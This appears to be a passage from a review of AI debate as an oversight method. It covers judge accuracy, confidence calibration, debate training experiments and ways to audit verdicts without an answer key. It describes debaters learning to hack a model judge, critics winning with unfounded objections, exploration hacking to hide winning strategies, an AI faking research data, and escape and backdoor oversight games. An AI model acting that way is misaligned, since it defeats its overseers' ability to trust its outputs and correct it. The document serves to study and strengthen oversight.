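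*SLMJury* (2026) also found little benefit from combining judges when small language models decided whether answers were correct. The best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single judge 89.55%. The best judges made mostly the same mistakes, so outvoting one of them rarely helped. Having the models discuss their verdicts lowered accuracy slightly. The researchers point out that a jury of models with different weaknesses might do better, but choosing one would require knowing in advance which questions each model gets wrong.

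According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued in a 2026 paper that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce this risk. If twelve jurors all prefer long answers, a debater who writes at length persuades all twelve. A jury should therefore include people or models with different beliefs and weaknesses, and they should vote before they discuss the debate.

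### How much a judge's confidence shows

Weighted voting assumes that confident judges are more likely to be right. After a debate, this was true of the people in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. They pooled the judgments of people who had read a debate and discarded those below a certain level of confidence:

| Judgments included | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 61.3% |
| Confidence of 75 or more | 74.0% |
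| Confidence of 85 or more | 75.0% |

Someone could accept only the verdicts that reach a threshold like this. But even the most confident judges were wrong about a quarter of the time, so a person who reported a confidence of 85 was overconfident on average. Only 27.6% of the judgments reached the highest threshold.

Rahman and colleagues also found that judges were overconfident, especially when they were more than 80% sure. The judges' Brier score was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the judges' probabilities were only slightly more useful than that after debates, and worse after consultancies.

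A confidence threshold that works for one procedure may fail for another. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, average confidence rose from 58 to 68 after a debate, and accuracy rose too. After consultancy, in which the judge hears only one side, confidence rose more, from 57 to 73, but slightly fewer people were right than before. A judge may feel surer simply because nobody has raised an objection.

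## Whether verdicts stay correct when debaters are trained to win

Most of the judges described so far read debates between models that had not been trained to win. But Irving and colleagues designed debate as a training method, and training changes the debaters. A judge who is right 90% of the time at the start of training may be right much less often by the end, even if the judge stays the same.

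### How a judge's record can get worse

Debate training rewards whoever persuades this particular judge, so being right helps only as far as this judge can recognise it.

Suppose a judge accepts 4 of every 100 wrong answers because those four share a feature the judge mistakes for quality. Training rewards those four as much as correct answers and doesn't reward the other 96, so the model gradually produces more wrong answers with the feature and fewer without it. If half of the model's wrong answers eventually have the feature, the false acceptance rate rises from 4% to 50%.

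A model trained to win debates may do so by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. Researchers call this reward hacking, or judge hacking when the reward comes from a judge's verdicts. It doesn't have to be intentional, because training would favour the same habits even if the model didn't know the judge was making mistakes.

A reward that keeps rising while the verdicts agree less and less with the answer key is a warning sign. A rising reward alone could mean that the answers are improving, so in their 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues defined reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC, which measures how well verdicts track correctness.

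A fall in MCC is not proof on its own, because MCC can also fall when the model improves. More of its answers are then correct, and its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. If the model's accuracy is falling too, improvement can't be the explanation.

### An early success with hidden stories

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported the first significant gain in judge accuracy from training language models to debate. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on questions about stories that the judge could not see. The model debated a copy of itself, with each copy defending an assigned answer. It wrote pairs of speeches for the same side and was trained to favour the one that left the judge more confident in that side, without any use of the answer key.

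The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on judgments from earlier debates and consultancies. Before that training, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants defended the correct answer only half the time.

Debate training raised judge accuracy by four percentage points, a gain very unlikely to be due to chance. Training consultants to persuade the same judge produced no such rise. The judge was also shown two consultancies at once, one for each answer, with neither consultant having seen the other's argument. This closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, so much of debate's advantage came from the judge hearing both sides. But the judge still didn't become more accurate as the consultants became more persuasive.

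The debaters' main advantage was that they had read the story. The judge was otherwise the more capable model, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when training makes debaters more skilled than their judge.

### Mathematics with a judge that never changes

The 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tests that situation more directly. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. They kept the judge, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, fixed throughout. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that but soon surpassed it.

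The same model played both proposer and critic, and the judge could not see its private reasoning. The researchers used the answer key only to measure results, except in one comparison run where they trained the model directly on the key.

Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily. The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose and then declined. With a critic, the reward rose less, MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

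| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 3 | 72.6% | Declined |
| Judge also reads a critique | 4 | 74.7% | Held steady |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% | Levelled off |

The earlier calculation that debate recovered 45% of the gap uses these peaks. That percentage is uncertain, partly because only one run used the answer key. If that run's true peak were 75.9%, the lower end of its 95% interval, debate would have recovered about two-thirds of the gap.

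The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak. They warn that this is overconfident, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent evidence.

Comparing the peaks also makes the version without a critic look better than it is. The researchers found each peak by checking answers against the key, but a developer without a key wouldn't know when to stop training and could easily go past the peak. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider the steady accuracy more important in practice than the two extra points.

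Kenton and colleagues matched proposers and critics from different stages of training against each other to look for the cycling between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had worried about. Proposers improved over roughly the first 40% of training and critics over the first 25%, with no clear sign of cycling.

Two attempts to help the judge without adding an opponent did not work. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, hacking set in faster than when it read a single solution. When the proposer had to write in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

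In another test, they instructed the proposer to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to about the usual peak. They suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. They call this a relatively mild test because they did not try it on a model that had learned to mislead through training.

### When the judge is weaker

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its explanations to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems alone. The judge's MCC held up worst without a critic, better with one, and best when the proposer could also reply to the critique. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order.

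When the reply was included, the proposer trained with the weakened judge was almost as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge and a critique alone. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, adding a reply showed no benefit.

Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made no difference with untrained debaters, but left open whether they would help in training. This result suggests that rebuttals can help when the judge depends heavily on the debaters. However, the researchers artificially handicapped this judge, and they were disappointed by what the debaters learned to write in the critique and the reply. They call the benefit of extra turns a tentative finding.

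The weakened judge's MCC started lower than the normal judge's, but with the reply it fell about as fast as the normal judge's did with only a critique. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level for keeping answers accurate. If so, testing a judge only before the debaters are trained is not enough. For example, a judge whose MCC stays at 0.5 may be a better choice than one whose MCC drops from 0.7 to 0.2.

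### Limiting the critic

The critic can exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs with no length limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards longer text. In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. They think the critic also has an inherent advantage, because it can tailor its argument to a finished solution, whereas the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any critique.

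To fix this, they limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and reduced the critic's reward if it wrote more. Training went similarly under all three limits.

The limit also restricts honest criticism. A critic can point out a wrong multiplication in ten words, but may need a page to explain why a plausible step fails in one unusual case. If the critic can't explain such errors, the judge may accept the solutions that contain them. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably produces judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in some way. Their positive result is therefore evidence for debate with a carefully balanced critic, and developers would have to find the right balance again for other subjects.

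They also trained a critic using the answer key, keeping the proposer fixed. When they rewarded the critic for correctly saying whether a solution was right, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. A critic can therefore learn to recognise a wrong solution and still struggle to convince the judge. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too erratic for the critic to learn from, or that the judge may have changed its first verdict too rarely.

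### Better answers and worse verdicts

Kenton and colleagues report a less encouraging result from Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. The proposer's answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with unfounded objections, so judge hacking got worse as training went on.

Answers can improve while verdicts get worse. Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate training, points out that this is because answers improve as long as the judge favours correct ones on average.

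Here is an invented example in which 80% of the proposer's answers are correct:

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the critic learns to hack | 90% | 40% | 84% |
| Afterwards | 30% | 5% | 43% |

Afterwards, the judge is wrong more often than right. Yet a correct answer is six times as likely to earn the reward as a wrong one, so the proposer still has a reason to answer correctly.

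Whether this counts as success depends on what the developer wants. Kenton and colleagues plan to keep only the proposer's first answer after training and discard the rest of the debate. They say the critic may even lie, as long as the proposer's answers end up correct and well-intentioned. A developer with that aim could accept the second row of the table. But for a developer who wanted to use the verdicts themselves, for example to decide which of a model's answers to act on, they would be less accurate than a coin toss.

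Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to the setups. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could already solve, and their judge could already tell most right answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues think this led them to handicap the model by restricting the length of its reasoning. Kenton and colleagues used more capable models and harder problems, which left both proposer and critic with more to learn.

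This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing one of these factors at a time. The 150-word limit may also explain part of the difference, since Kenton and colleagues' critic hacked the judge when there was no limit.

Training can also go wrong in a debate format designed to have better incentives. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train language models for prover-estimator debate, on tasks with long texts and checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

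### Whether the critic needs training

Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment tested a cheaper substitute in 2026. Like Khan and colleagues, who made debaters more persuasive by picking the best of several arguments, its researchers selected from a model's existing outputs instead of changing the model:

1. The model writes 50 solutions to a question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique.
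2. A weaker judge gives each resulting debate a score, which is the probability that the solution is correct.
3. The researchers calculate which solution a proposer would submit if it could choose the highest-scoring one from a sample of, say, ten. They can also let the critic choose the critique that lowers the score most.
4. They check how often the chosen solution is actually correct.

This takes more than 50,000 model outputs per question, which cost about $500 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the main results cover only 28questions on programming, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and proofs in Lean.

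On the programming questions, a proposer with more solutions to choose from won more often but was correct less often, so selection alone was enough to produce judge hacking. On the puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic reduced hacking on the programming questions and the proofs. Adding a rebuttal helped on the programming questions and the puzzles but lowered accuracy on the proofs.

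Surprisingly, choosing the most damaging critique was no better, within the margin of error, than using an ordinary one. In a follow-up analysis, extra critiques helped mainly when the researchers averaged the judge's scores over many of them. If this is true of real training, developers may not need to train the critic, although the original argument for debate relies on both debaters learning to win.

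Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary training runs. Using a fixed critic was no better than using none, and sometimes worse, so they concluded that the critic must be trained alongside the proposer.

Both results could be correct. Selection can only find solutions the model would already write sometimes, and an ordinary critic may be able to handle those. Training can teach a proposer habits it never had before, and a fixed critic can't adapt to them. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that a stronger critic might help only once the proposer has learned to get past an ordinary one.

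### When the gap gets wider

All these experiments involve a modest gap in ability between judge and debaters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect of a larger gap by having language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop another system from misbehaving. In the debate game, the overseer was a judge who had to pick the correct side.

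They measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A player rated 400 points above another should win about 10 games out of 11. For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They then estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system rated 400 points higher. Their estimates include intermediate overseers, each checking a slightly stronger system, wherever this would help.

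| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group find its secret enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

Elasky and colleagues note that debate has the highest figure of the four games, but it is less than two percentage points better than guessing. A judge who picks a side at random succeeds half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other three games. As the gap grows, success in debate settles at about 50%, while in the other games it falls further.

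These figures are extrapolations to a gap of 400 points. The debating models had ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, so the widest gap between any two was 274 points. The researchers also used only 20 questions from each of four question sets.

Engels and colleagues also had a more hopeful finding. On most of the question sets, models with more general ability were better judges but no better at getting a judge to reach the wrong verdict. A developer might therefore gain more from a better judge than it would lose to better debaters. But they gave the debaters instructions and did not train them, so the result doesn't show whether abler debaters would become better at misleading a particular judge after learning which arguments it accepts.

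### Watching for hacking without an answer key

A developer who trains a model on questions with no answer key can see the rewards, the debates and the judge's explanations, but not whether the answers are correct. Some of the usual checks are less useful than they seem.

The reward is the easiest measure to track, but it rises both when answers improve and when the model hacks the judge. It is even harder to interpret in a debate because one side's gain is the other's loss, so a steady reward may mean that neither side is learning or that both are changing at the same pace. Matching debaters from different stages of training, as Kenton and colleagues did, can show whether they are still getting better at winning, but not whether they are winning by being right.

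Testing a model on problems it did not see in training is a poor way to detect judge hacking. Developers often use this test because a model that does much worse on new problems has probably learned something specific to the training problems. But Kenton and colleagues found a smaller difference between old and new problems when the reward came from a judge than when it came from the answer key. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next, so a habit that fools the judge on one problem will also fool it on others. A high reward on new problems can therefore be a sign that the hacking works on those problems too.

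The judge's behaviour may give some warning, which a developer could notice without knowing the correct answers. In the runs without a critic, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its checking became more superficial. But the weakened judge's explanations also got shorter in every version, including the one where accuracy held up best. Shorter explanations are therefore a reason to investigate rather than proof of hacking. The same is true if the critic suddenly starts winning almost every debate, since the solutions might really be wrong.

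People can also read a sample of the debates. Kenton and colleagues expect an AI judge to give the individual verdicts while people audit the results and revise the rules. An auditor may recognise a bad argument without being able to solve the problem. However, in the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critic made bad arguments while the proposer's answers improved.

Kenton and colleagues also suggest using a more powerful model in place of the answer key. The developer would train with one judge and occasionally have the stronger one evaluate the answers. If the training judge's approval kept rising while the stronger judge's fell, the developer would have good reason to stop. But the two judges might share a weakness and approve the same wrong answers, and a developer training the most capable model would have no stronger judge to use.

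None of these checks shows when accuracy has peaked, so the developer has to choose when to stop without knowing how much accuracy would be lost by stopping late. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the loss was small with a critic and much larger without one.

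## Deciding whether to trust a verdict when no answer key exists

Suppose a materials company asks an AI system to plan experiments and holds a debate about each plan. One system proposes the plan, another criticises it, and a smaller model judges whether it is sound. The company has no answer key for new plans, but it can still gather evidence about the verdicts:

1. Test the judge and critic on similar questions that have answer keys.
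2. Repeat some debates with the speaking order and sides swapped.
3. Insert known errors and count how many the debates catch.
4. Send doubtful verdicts to further review.
5. Audit a random sample by slower means.
6. Return to old verdicts when outcomes become known.

The company should do the tests, swaps and insertions before it acts on any verdict, and keep reviewing and auditing for as long as it uses debates.

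### Testing on questions with a key

The company could start by testing on plans for experiments it has already run, some of which turned out to be flawed. The test should check two conditions proposed by Elasky and colleagues: the critic does better than the judge working alone, and the judge verifies the critic's claims.

The test also gives the judge's error rates. Suppose that, like Judge B in the earlier example, the judge accepts 85% of correct plans and 40% of wrong ones. How far the company can trust an accepted plan still depends on how many plans were correct to begin with:

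| Correct plans out of 100 | Correct plans accepted | Wrong plans accepted | Share of accepted plans that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 68 | 8 | 89% |
| 40 | 34 | 24 | 59% |

The judge is equally good in both rows. If the proposer makes more mistakes on harder problems, an accepted answer to one of those problems is less likely to be correct, even if the judge's error rates stay the same.

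The company doesn't know how many new plans are correct, but it can estimate this from how many the judge accepts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula, which in terms of acceptance rates is:

share correct = (share accepted − false acceptance rate) / (acceptance rate for correct answers − false acceptance rate)

If the judge accepts 58% of new plans, the estimate is (58 − 40) / (85 − 40), or 40%. If it accepts 76%, the estimate is 80%.

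*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the formula becomes unstable when the judge can barely tell right answers from wrong ones. If a judge accepts 55% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, a rise in acceptances from 52% to 54% would move the estimated share of correct answers from 40% to 80%. The formula is also unreliable when the judge has been tested on only a few wrong answers. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), researchers had only three labelled examples of one kind of error in a film catalogue, and three of their four corrected percentages came out below zero.

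The formula also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on new questions as on the test. A bigger test makes the estimate more precise but, according to *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), does not remove this assumption.

### Swapping the order and the sides

The company can next repeat a debate with the other side speaking first. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) found that when models decided legal disputes, reversing the order of the parties changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. Some models favoured one position in the order, while others were inconsistent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the common rule of accepting a model judge's verdict only if it holds in both orders and otherwise recording a tie. The company could treat a tie as a reason for further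 review.

Swapping sides tests whether the verdict depends on which model argues each side. The model that attacked the plan now defends it, and the other model attacks it. If the judge sides with the same model both times, the verdict probably depended on that model's skill or style. When both debaters are copies of one model, swapping sides shows little more than repeating the debate would.

A verdict that stays the same after these swaps may still be wrong, because a judge with a false belief can make the same mistake every time. A single swap is also a weak test of consistency, because a judge who tossed a coin would give the same verdict in both orders half the time. With all four combinations of order and sides, that judge would give the same verdict throughout one time in eight.

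### Inserting known errors

The company could take a plan that its specialists consider sound, remove the comparison sample, and hold a debate about the altered version. It should record separately whether the critic found the error and whether the judge then rejected the plan, so that it can tell which of the two needs improvement.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) used this method on AI systems that review scientific papers. It added 100 errors to ten psychology papers, based on a list of 62 kinds of error. Some were deletions, such as removing the sentence that explained how a study calculated its main measure. The experiment counted missed errors but not false alarms, so a system that objected to everything would have done well.

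*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a design that counts both the errors an AI reviewer catches and the false alarms it raises. The AI system reviews four versions of each paper. One is unaltered, and the other three contain four inserted errors each, ranging from subtle to blatant across the versions. Complaints about the unaltered version count as false alarms, although some may be right, since published papers also contain mistakes.

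An inserted error has to be a real error. *Tampered ML* (2026) added flaws to the designs of published machine learning experiments, then showed human reviewers the original and altered designs side by side. The reviewers chose the sounder design before learning what the flaw was, then said whether the flaw was fair and consequential.

The error must also carry no sign that someone planted it. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) found that its fabricated claims had identifiers containing the word "SEED", which a model could take as such a sign.

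Even well-made inserted mistakes may be easier to catch than natural ones. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 question Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers to the expert science questions in GPQA. When they instructed Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it in 12 of 198 cases (6%). When they also told Sonnet that its questioner was a smaller model, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 of 198 cases (9%). But when Sonnet was trying to answer correctly and started with a wrong answer, Haiku accepted that answer in 7 of 47 cases (15%). With only 47 cases, the difference could be due to chance, but it is plausible because Sonnet's own mistakes were on questions it found difficult, and Haiku probably found many of them difficult too.

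Training can widen the difference between errors inserted to test a debate and the errors an AI system makes itself. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that training a system for human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves those they overlook. A high catch rate for inserted errors therefore shows that the debate can catch errors of those kinds, but not what share of the system's own errors it catches.

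### Reviewing doubtful verdicts

If a verdict changed in a swap or the judge was unsure, the company can send it to a stronger judge or a specialist. Judges are often overconfident after debates, so the company should use its test questions to set the confidence threshold for sending verdicts on. If verdicts given with 90% confidence were right only 75% of the time on those questions, the company should treat them as 75% reliable.

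*Trust or Escalate* (2024) presents a system of this kind, in which a cheap model gives a verdict when its confidence is high and otherwise passes the question to a stronger model. The method guarantees a chosen level of agreement with people. In one test on comparisons of chatbot answers, it agreed with people more than 80% of the time while deciding almost 80% of the cases. But a verdict can agree with people and still be wrong. If people prefer the longer of two answers regardless of accuracy, a judge can meet the guarantee by choosing the longer one too.

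A reviewer with limited time may do better with several small checks than one large one. Zhang and colleagues give the example of checking whether an AI system has correctly multiplied two large matrices (tables of numbers). The reviewer could redo the whole multiplication, or make five quick checks using random numbers. Each quick check, if done properly, would expose a wrong result at least half the time.

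| Method | Highest chance of accepting a wrong result | Lowest chance of accepting a correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Redo the multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five quick checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Both methods take the same total effort. The quick checks let fewer wrong results through because each is easier to do without a mistake, but a correct result has to pass all five. These figures depend on how reliably a person would work, which Zhang and colleagues assumed but did not measure. For experimental plans, there may also be no quick check that would expose half of the bad ones.

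Reviewing only doubtful verdicts misses those where the judge was confident but wrong, so the company also needs to review a random sample of verdicts.

### Auditing a random sample

Suppose the company picks 300 verdicts at random, has specialists spend several days checking each, and finds no errors. If 1% of all verdicts were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 is 0.049. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%.

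For any sample with no errors, the limit is roughly three divided by the sample size, so a limit of 0.1% would require about 3,000 error-free audits. If the specialists had found one error among the 300, the limit would have been about 1.6%.

The 1% limit relies on two conditions:

- **The audit is reliable.** If the specialists notice only half of all wrong verdicts, finding none supports a limit of about 2%. If they are fooled by the same arguments as the judge, the audit may say nothing about those errors.
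- **Later cases resemble the sample.** The limit may no longer hold if the company retrains the proposer or starts planning a different kind of experiment.

The limit also applies only to the verdicts as a whole. If 30 of the 300 concerned experiments with explosive materials, finding no errors among those 30 supports a limit of about 10% for that group. A company that cares most about explosive materials should audit more of those verdicts.

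Auditors should not see the verdict before reaching their own. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed its human labellers the model judge's verdict, which may have influenced them. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) instead hid the verdicts of three model judges from a human annotator, who could also answer "can't tell". The audit included extra borderline cases, then weighted the results by how common each kind of case was. The annotator agreed with two judges on every case they could decide, but with the third on only seven of ten cases. The weighted results suggested that the third judge was right only 55% of the time when it reported the behaviour it was looking for. Ten cases are too few for a precise figure, but enough to show that this judge needed more testing.

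### Learning from outcomes

Eventually the company runs some of the experiments and learns whether the plans worked. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the debate. But the company won't detect false rejections unless it also runs a few rejected plans, chosen at random from those that would be cheap and harmless if they failed.

Outcomes can also arrive too late. Bowkis and colleagues note that most physicists in the 19th century believed light travelled through a substance called the aether. Experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905 changed their minds, and the delay did little harm. But if a developer wrongly concludes that a dangerous AI system is safe, it may release the system before discovering the mistake.

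Until outcomes arrive, the other checks may all share one weakness. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten research papers that suggest an AI system is safe but all rest on the same mistaken assumption. Together they are much weaker evidence than ten independent papers. Similarly, if the company's specialists labelled the old plans, wrote the inserted errors and carried out the audit, all three checks would miss any kind of flaw that those specialists never recognise. Having different people do each task would help.

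### A safety case based on debate

Someone who knows the error rate still has to decide whether it is low enough. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, outlines how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe despite making some errors.

They imagine an AI system that does AI research for its developer. It works in a datacentre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours, sends back something like a research paper, and then the developer resets the datacentre. They concentrate on the risk that the system sabotages the research, for example by faking data. The developer would have to defend four claims:

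1. Training has taught the debaters to play the debate game well, so neither could do much better with a different strategy.
2. Debaters who play this well give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during use, because the developer keeps holding debates about the system's work and retraining it on the results.
4. The system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

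A major gap in the support for the first claim is **exploration hacking**, in which a system avoids trying certain winning strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, both debaters might never use a good counterargument because they want to hide it from people. Buhl and colleagues suggest keeping one debater fixed and training its opponent further. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence it wasn't holding back. But Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to reliably rule out exploration hacking.

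The second claim is difficult because the developer has no answer key. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare the real debate with an imaginary one that follows every possible argument and counterargument, with a human judgment at the end of each path. The developer would have to show that the real debate gives nearly the same answers as the imaginary one, although obfuscated or unstable arguments could make them differ. It would also have to show that the imaginary debate's answers are mostly true.

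Trusting a verdict without an answer key requires what Buhl and colleagues call good human input, meaning that people reward correct answers reliably enough when they judge. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to cancel out over many debates, but systematic ones would keep rewarding the same kind of wrong answer. A developer could compare people's judgments with known answers in mathematics, but the results might not apply to other subjects. There, the developer could look for known biases but might miss unknown ones. Buhl and colleagues also say it is hard to know how much systematic error is too much, and they expect this to be one of the most challenging parts of the argument.

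The fourth claim explains why the argument can tolerate some errors. Nobody knows which errors the judges will miss, so Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as it could be. They then ask how many bad actions the system would need to succeed at sabotage. Suppose the system takes 10,000 actions in a session and 0.1% of them, or ten, are bad. If faking a convincing result takes 50 bad actions, the system is very unlikely to manage it before the reset. If one is enough, the low error rate offers little protection, because the system could behave badly only on the action that matters.

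The sketch covers only **low-stakes** settings, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage, because retraining keeps small errors from adding up but can't undo a disaster.

As an extra check on the finished research paper, the developer holds several debates about it and uses the paper only if it passes all of them, because one false paper could mislead the developer. Like a majority vote over repeated debates, this helps much less if the judge makes the same mistake every time.

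Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

### From easy questions to hard ones

The most serious objection to this procedure is that a judge may do well on questions with known answers and badly on harder ones. Bowkis and colleagues point out that we cannot directly measure how well a skill carries over to a task if we cannot evaluate performance on that task.

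Zhang and colleagues provide an example of a test that would have misled its users. They also had Haiku question Sonnet on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very difficult academic questions. These are the shares of Sonnet's first answers that Haiku accepted without Sonnet changing them:

| Questions | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 101 of 151 (67%) | 7 of 47 (15%) |
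| HLE | 24 of 96 (25%) | 134 of 417 (32%) |

An acceptance was good evidence that an answer was correct on GPQA, but Haiku accepted wrong answers at a slightly higher rate than correct ones on HLE. Someone who used the GPQA error rates to interpret the HLE verdicts would have estimated that about two-thirds of the accepted answers were correct, when only 24 of 158 (15%) were.

Only one model defended an answer in this experiment, so a debate with a good critic might have gone better. A more capable pair also did better on HLE. When Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned GPT-5.5, it accepted 73% of GPT-5.5's correct first answers and 37% of its wrong ones.

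Other research suggests that checking gets harder as problems do. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models were generally worse at checking answers on the kinds of task they were worse at solving. Some tasks were easier to check than their difficulty would suggest, such as sudoku, where anyone can quickly confirm that a finished grid follows the rules. A stronger judge may not help enough. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), models that were better at solving problems were also better at checking answers to medium-difficulty problems, but this advantage levelled off on hard ones.

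One reply is that checking may remain easier than solving even on hard problems. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had models write solutions to difficult mathematics problems and then check their own steps. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps accurately than they had got right. But if 70% of a model's steps are right, it can judge 70% of them accurately by approving every step, so a higher figure shows only that it did better than automatic approval.

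A more promising reply is to make the test questions harder. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that an expert can check but a non-expert can't, as in sandwiching, and research problems solved after the model's training data ended. The materials company could hold debates about experiments that finished last month, using only what its staff knew when they wrote the plans. The debaters could not have memorised the results, and the plans would be about as difficult as the new ones.

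The company could also sort its test questions by difficulty. If the judge accepts 10% of wrong answers at every level, the company can reasonably expect a similar rate on slightly harder questions. If the rate rises from 5% to 10% to 20% as difficulty increases, the company should expect an even higher rate on those questions. Engels and colleagues made a similar projection for larger gaps in ability, but a projection can miss a sudden change.

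If the new questions are much harder than any with a known answer, the company can limit what depends on the verdicts. It could begin with experiments that are cheap, safe and quick to run, and use debates for more important decisions only after enough of those verdicts have turned out to be right.
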